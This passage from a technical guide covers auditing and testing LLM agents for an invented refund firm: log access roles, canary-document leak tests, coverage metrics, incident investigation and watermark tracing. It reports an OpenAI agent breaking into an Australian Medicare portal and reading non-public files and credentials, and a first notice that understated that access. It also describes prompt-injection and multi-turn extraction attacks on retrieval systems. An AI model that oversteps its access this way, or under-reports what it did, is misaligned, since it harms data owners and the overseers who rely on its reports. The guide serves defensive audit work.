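The log also records staff activity in detail. Each refund entry includes an employee's identity and the time to the millisecond, so a manager could calculate how many cases employee E-220 handles in an hour or how long her breaks last. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* warns that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers.

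The firm collected this data to investigate the agent's actions, so using it to measure staff performance needs a separate justification. The firm should tell employees what the log contains and who can search it by name. In some countries, including Germany, it may also have to involve the works council, which represents employees. To make the limits on searching by name more credible, the firm can log a keyed hash of each employee's number and release the key only for a specific investigation.

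Access to the rest of the log should depend on the reader's job:

- Security staff can search tools, times, decisions and refusal codes, which are enough to notice an unusual pattern.
- An investigator can decrypt particular entries after a second person has approved the request.
- An outside auditor receives the entries selected for review, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the published log.
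- The log's administrators manage the storage but have no decryption keys.
- The agent has no access, since an injected instruction could otherwise make it search the log for other customers' data.

The firm should also record each search and decryption in a separate log, so that an investigator who looks up a neighbour's refunds leaves a trace. Someone other than the investigators should review this log regularly.

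## Testing the controls and investigating incidents

The refund firm has permission filters, retrieval limits and a protected log, but it still has to check whether they work together. A filter that passed its developer's tests may not cover a tool added later, and a log with valid signatures may be missing important calls. The firm therefore needs a test to run before launch and after each change, and a way to investigate incidents that the controls fail to prevent.

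### Planting documents that a user must not receive

The most direct test is to put a document in the store that a particular user must not receive, then try to get it out as that user. The firm can do this in seven steps:

1. Set up a copy of the agent with the live system's rules, invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money.
2. Plant marked documents. Each contains a unique code and an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as the closing date of a depot that doesn't exist.
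3. Create a test user for each role, and write down which marked documents each user may receive.
4. Run the same tasks as every user. Include ordinary requests, direct attempts to get the documents, injected instructions in complaints, and follow-up questions.
5. Compare the IDs of the items retrieved in each run with the list. Then search the agent's replies, emails and tool arguments for the codes and the invented facts.
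6. Turn off the permission filter in the copy and repeat the forbidden requests, which should now retrieve the marked documents.
7. Check that the log has an entry for every call, including the refused ones.

The sixth step is easy to leave out. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on clinical notes in which the attack recovered almost nothing even from the unprotected system, so its low score against the defended one was weak evidence that the defense worked. Likewise, if the forbidden requests fail with the filter off, they are bad at finding the document and can't show whether the filter works. The test also needs users who are allowed to read each marked document, because otherwise a filter that blocks everybody would pass.

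The invented facts are there because a model can disclose a document's contents without copying its wording. In their own tests on Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues used a guard that reduced the copying of 20-token passages to zero. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A test for copied wording alone would have passed that system. One input filter in their survey blocked attempts in English but left 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili, so a firm whose customers write in several languages should test in all of them.

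The answer and the retrieved items need separate checks, since they can disagree.

| Marked document retrieved? | Marked fact in the answer? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A pass, if the same request works with the filter off |
| Yes | No | The access control failed, and the model happened not to repeat the fact |
| Yes | Yes | The access control failed and the user received the data |
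| No | Yes | The fact came from somewhere else, such as the agent's memory or a call missing from the log |

A tester who reads only the answers would count the second row as a success, but the agent might reveal the fact in response to the same user's next question.

Which tests to rerun depends on the change. A new model may choose different tools and repeat more of what it reads, so the firm should run whole tasks again, even though the database filters have not changed. After rebuilding the index or changing permissions, it should rerun the retrieval tests for every role. After adding a tool, it should run the full set, because the tool may have its own route to the data. For small changes, such as an edited tool description, a fixed set of perhaps 50 runs is quick enough to do every time.

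The firm can also put a few marked documents containing invented facts in the live store, in folders that no employee or agent may open, and raise an alarm if the log shows that an agent retrieved one. These documents should stay out of folders that staff use, because somebody might believe them.

Tests with planted documents cannot detect wrong labels on real ones, because the testers labelled the planted ones correctly. A person still has to check who can open each document in a random sample of real ones.

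### What a clean test proves

Suppose the firm runs 1,000 trials and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each trial leaks independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, approximately three divided by the number of trials. It means that a leak rate much above 0.3% would probably have produced at least one leak in the test, not that 0.3% of trials leak.

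A test report has to define a trial, because the definition determines how a company should apply the leak rate. At a rate of 0.3%, a company that makes 500,000 calls a day would have 1,500 leaking calls a day if each trial was one call, or 375 leaking tasks out of 125,000 if each trial was a whole task of four calls.

Ruling out rarer leaks takes many more trials. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one call a day leaks, the company would need about 1.5 million clean trials. For rare failures, it is better to enforce the rule in the database, which applies it to every query. The company can then use the trials to look for mistakes in how it set up the rule.

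The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the filter fails on particular questions, 1,000 trials made by rewording 20 questions are closer to 20 independent trials, and 20 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 14%. The bound does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose their requests at random.

If a trial leaks data, the firm should fix the fault and test again with both the old cases and new ones. Passing the old cases after the fix is weak evidence, because the developers now know exactly what those cases contain.

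### Comparing the log with the database

The marked documents test access, and the firm can test the gateway's log by comparing it with a record that the gateway does not write, such as the database's own log. Suppose the database's log contains 10,000 queries from the agent's account over a given period, and 9,940 of them match an entry in the gateway's log. Coverage is then 99.4%, and the firm needs to explain the other 60 queries.

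The firm should match individual queries to gateway entries instead of only comparing totals, since 60 missing entries and 60 false ones would cancel out. The gateway can make this easy by passing its call ID to the database with each query. The firm should also investigate gateway entries that have no matching query. Some will be refused calls that never reached the database, but a successful lookup without a matching query suggests a cached result or a false record.

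An invented breakdown of the 60 shows why someone has to look at each one:

- 41 are automatic checks that the database is running. They are not agent actions, so they should not count at all.
- 12 are repeats that the software sent after losing its connection. The log already has the calls they belong to.
- Seven came from a reporting tool that connects straight to the database with the agent's password.

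After these corrections, 9,952 of 9,959 queries have an entry, so coverage is 99.93%. Any one of the seven unlogged queries could have read all 40,000 customer records, so the firm should fix the reporting tool despite the high coverage.

This comparison covers only queries from one account. If the agent also has the password to a second database account, the 10,000 queries don't include those it makes from that account. The database's log also contains no emails or card payments, so the firm needs to make the same comparison with the mail server and the payment system.

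Nian and colleagues define coverage more generally, together with two measures of whether the entries are any use. The example values below are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with at least one recoverable field ÷ all relevant actions | 9,952 ÷ 9,959 = 99.93% | Entries that contain almost nothing |
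| Record fidelity | The share of needed fields that an auditor can recover, averaged over the recorded actions | (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 95% | One missing field that matters more than the rest |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules that the record can decide ÷ all rules | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% | Frequent breaches, since a rule that the agent broke still counts as decidable |

The record fidelity example uses the four tool calls made for one refund. The entries for the order, the policy and the payment are complete. The entry for the customer lookup scores 0.8 because it has four of the five fields it needs. It is missing the list of customers whose records the lookup returned. The average is 95%, yet nobody could use this log to tell a customer whether the agent had retrieved her details. Reporting fidelity for each tool and naming the missing fields is more useful.

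To calculate the share of decidable rules, someone takes a sample of real cases and tries to decide from the log whether each rule was followed. In the example, three of the 20 rules can't be decided this way because supervisors give some approvals by telephone. The firm could raise the share to 100% without changing the agent by moving those approvals into a system that records them.

Nian and colleagues also measure gaps in a log's coverage of the phases of a run, such as retries and handovers. They count missing steps as well as missing phases, because two logs can each cover 90% of the phases while one is missing a single step and the other is missing 1,000.

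Commercial products can have gaps of this kind. In 2025, a security researcher reported that Microsoft's Copilot had read files without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. Customers should therefore recheck the vendor's exported log against known documents after each update. They should also vary the requests, because an assistant may log some ways of reading a file but not others.

### Investigating a misdirected email

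Suppose a customer, Ms Marsh, asks the refund firm for her order history so she can find an invoice. An employee passes the request to the agent. The next day, Ms Marsh complains that the email she received contains somebody else's orders.

Before anyone changes the agent, the firm should switch off its email tool and preserve the evidence by copying the relevant parts of the log and the keys to any encrypted content. It should also suspend scheduled deletion, because the firm's retention rule would delete the text of the email after 60 days, and the mail server or the database may delete its own log within a week. The investigator checks the copy against the last digest that the auditor holds and records who receives the copy.

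Investigators can use the message ID and time on Ms Marsh's copy of the email to find the tool call that sent it. The mail server's log links the ID to a request from the agent's email tool, and the gateway's log has the matching call in run R-7212. If the gateway's log had no such call, the agent would have sent the email by an unrecorded route, which would be a bigger problem than one wrong email.

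**Trace the data and the authority.** The investigator lists the calls in the run:

| Call | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| C-1 | Customer search for "Marsh": two records returned, K-1182 and K-3340 |
| C-2 | Order history for K-3340: 14 orders returned |
| C-3 | Email to the address on K-1182's record: allowed under rule 11, sent |

The complaint came from K-1182, so the agent emailed the right person, but it had K-3340's order history in its context when it wrote the email. This alone does not prove that the email contained that history. Wang and colleagues class such a link as a candidate until there is evidence of support. The investigator can settle the question by comparing the email with the 14 orders.

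Investigators can trace authorization separately. The employee was allowed to ask for the customer's order history, and the agent's token covered both customers because the surname search had returned them. Nothing in the run came from text written by an outsider, so a prompt injection is unlikely.

The run has only three calls, so a person can read it in a few minutes. Longer runs are much harder to read, and automatic tools may not help much. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of failures in multi-agent systems in which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

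**The investigator lists everyone affected.** The list must include K-3340, whose orders reached a stranger. To find other runs with the same fault, the investigator searches for every email sent to someone other than the customer whose orders the agent had just retrieved. Suppose this finds five more in 90 days, of which two went to people who share an account and three were unreported mistakes. The list should separate people whose data left the firm from people whose data only entered the agent's context, since the firm may have different obligations to each group. Under the GDPR, a firm normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm may have to send the notice before it knows how many people were affected.

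**An investigation should identify which rule the agent broke.** The firm's written policy says that order details may go only to the customer who placed the order, and the email broke it. But rule 11 in the gateway checks only that the address belongs to some customer, so the email passed. The agent made the mistake, and the firm's check could not catch it. An investigation that concluded only that the model confused two customers would leave that check unchanged.

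To correct the agent's access, the firm replaces the surname search with a lookup by order number or customer number. It changes the email tool so that ordinary code fills in the address from the same customer record as the orders. It then adds two invented customers called Marsh to the test set and repeats the run. It switches the email tool back on only after that run.

### Rules over sequences of calls

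Every call in run R-7212 was permitted, but the way the calls were combined was wrong. The search that found the three unreported mistakes applies a rule to a sequence of calls, and the firm can run it every day instead of waiting for the next complaint.

The table gives three more rules of this kind.

| Rule | How each call looks alone | Fields the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may change a customer's email address, send data to the new address and then change it back | Two routine corrections and an ordinary email | Customer, old and new address, order of the calls |
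| An approval must come before the payment it covers | A valid approval and a valid payment | Approval ID, and times that can be compared |
| After a refusal, the same request may not succeed in an altered form without a new approval | A refused call and a permitted one | Run, order number, arguments, refusal code |

The first sequence could be a way to steal a customer's order history and hide the theft. The customer's record would show the correct address afterwards, and a reviewer who sampled single log entries would find nothing wrong.

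Agent logs often lack the fields that such rules need. In the study of replayed logs that Shah and Kathrotia describe, they rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag generally risky types of action, which a rule about single calls can do just as well.

Timestamps can also mislead if they come from different clocks. In the £350 refund from the earlier example, the supervisor approved the payment 47 seconds before the agent tried again. If the approval server's clock were a minute fast, the log would show the approval after the payment, and a proper refund would look like a breach. The firm should synchronise its clocks and have the gateway record which approval it had received when it made its decision.

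Some sequences that match a rule will be innocent. For example, a customer may correct her email address, realise she was right the first time and ask the firm to change it back. So these rules are better suited to alerting a person than to blocking calls, at least at first. At 125,000 runs a day, a rule that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 produces about 12 false alarms a day, which one employee can review. Before turning on a new rule, the firm can run it over the last 90 days of the log to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

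### Comparing granted access with used access

The log also helps the firm remove access that the agent doesn't need. The firm has to get the list of granted permissions from the token service, the database and each tool, then compare it with the log. The table shows this comparison for 90 days of the refund agent's work, with invented figures.

| Access granted | Use in 90 days | Change |
|---|---|---|
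| Look up an order by number | 36,000 calls | None |
| Search customers by surname | 900 calls, 870 of them with an order number already in the request | Remove, and send the other 30 cases to a person |
| Read any customer's order history | 2,400 calls | Restrict to the customer in the current case |
| Refund up to £1,000 with a supervisor's approval | Largest refund £480 | Lower the limit to £500 |
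| Export the customer list | None | Remove |
| Refund an order more than a year old | None, but staff expect some after a product recall | Keep, with a person's approval each time |

A report of unused permissions would have caught the export tool but missed the surname search, which the agent used 900 times. In 870 of those calls, the agent could have used the order number instead. To find unneeded access like this, someone has to check the arguments of the calls as well as how many there were.

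An unused permission may still be necessary, since ninety days of logs may not include a product recall or the end of the financial year. Before removing a permission, the firm can have the gateway keep allowing the calls for a month while recording which ones it would have refused. It should also review real refusals, since the task may require a tool that the agent keeps requesting and never gets.

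The same comparison might have helped PocketOS before an agent deleted its production database. A list of everything the company's web-domain token could do, next to the few things the company had used it for, would have shown an unused permission to delete storage volumes.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a record can go unexamined. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

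| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
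| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, lists the access as happening on 18 June, which makes the delay before OpenAI's notice 84 days. Four in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia was the evening of 18 June in UTC, so both dates can be right. Counting from a UTC date to an Australian one makes the delay one day too long, which is a good reason to keep every log in UTC.

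OpenAI had enough evidence to explain in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. But the company found this evidence only when it reviewed old runs. Nian and colleagues define audit detection latency as the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it. That time may have been very short for OpenAI, but 54 days passed before anyone looked, so a firm should also measure how long a person takes to notice a violation.

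Searching old runs was also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The company now monitors tests as they run. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but 48 hours is much shorter than 83 days.

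Much less is public about the portal's own logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. In November, the government published 18 recommendations from its review and accepted all of them, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that it did not release the findings. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether the portal's logs missed the agent or nobody acted on what they contained, and these two faults need different remedies.

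OpenAI's first notice may also have been incomplete. It said the company's review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* later reported that the agent had. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. The refund firm could likewise send an early notice that separates what it has confirmed from what it is still checking. It should send the notice to a named person, because OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public and nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

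### When the log is missing

An investigator sometimes has no usable log. The agent may have bypassed the gateway, a supplier may have deleted its records, or somebody may have copied the agent's text into a report without the information attached to it.

Nian and colleagues describe one way to recover part of the story from the text alone, called implicit execution tracing. It is for systems in which several agents contribute to one document, and it works as follows:

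1. Each agent has a secret key, which an auditor can look up in a registry.
2. As an agent generates text, software uses the key to shift the probabilities of the next token slightly. Over many tokens, this leaves a statistical pattern in the text.
3. The auditor moves a window along the finished document and scores each stretch against every key.
4. Where the best-scoring key changes, the auditor infers that one agent stopped writing and another began.

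The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, and the order it recovered for the agents' passages had a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 to the true order.

When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution accuracy fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%. Other methods reached at most 4.17%, so the tracing recovered some information, but a method that fails more than three times in four cannot support a decision about who was responsible. The paper also leaves open how well the method would work against an attacker who tried to destroy the pattern.

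Even with a perfect score, the method can suggest only which agent wrote a passage. It cannot show which customer records that agent opened, whether a supervisor approved a payment or whether anyone broke a rule. The software also has to add the pattern while the agent is writing, so a firm that discovers a missing log cannot use the method on emails already written without the pattern.

The refund firm has only one agent, so knowing which agent wrote the email would not help its investigator. The investigator would learn more by collecting the records that other systems keep for their own purposes.

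| Surviving record | What it can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's copy of the email | What the firm disclosed, and when | Where the agent got the data |
| The mail server's log | Other emails from the same tool | Why the agent sent them |
| The database's log | Which queries the agent's account made around that time | Which employee's request they served, if everyone shares the account |
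| The payment system's records | Which refunds went through | Calls that the gateway refused |
| The token service's log | Which tokens the agent received, and for whom | What the agent did with them |

Matching these by time may give a plausible sequence, but it becomes less reliable as the agent gets busier. If the agent ran 30 database queries in the minute before the email, the investigator may not be able to tell which one returned the wrong orders. The firm may then have to treat every customer in those 30 results as possibly affected.

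The firm should sign and store the collected records at once to protect them from then on. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature cannot prove that nobody altered a record before it was signed. No analysis can recover a field that left no trace, so the investigator may have to report that a rule is undecidable.
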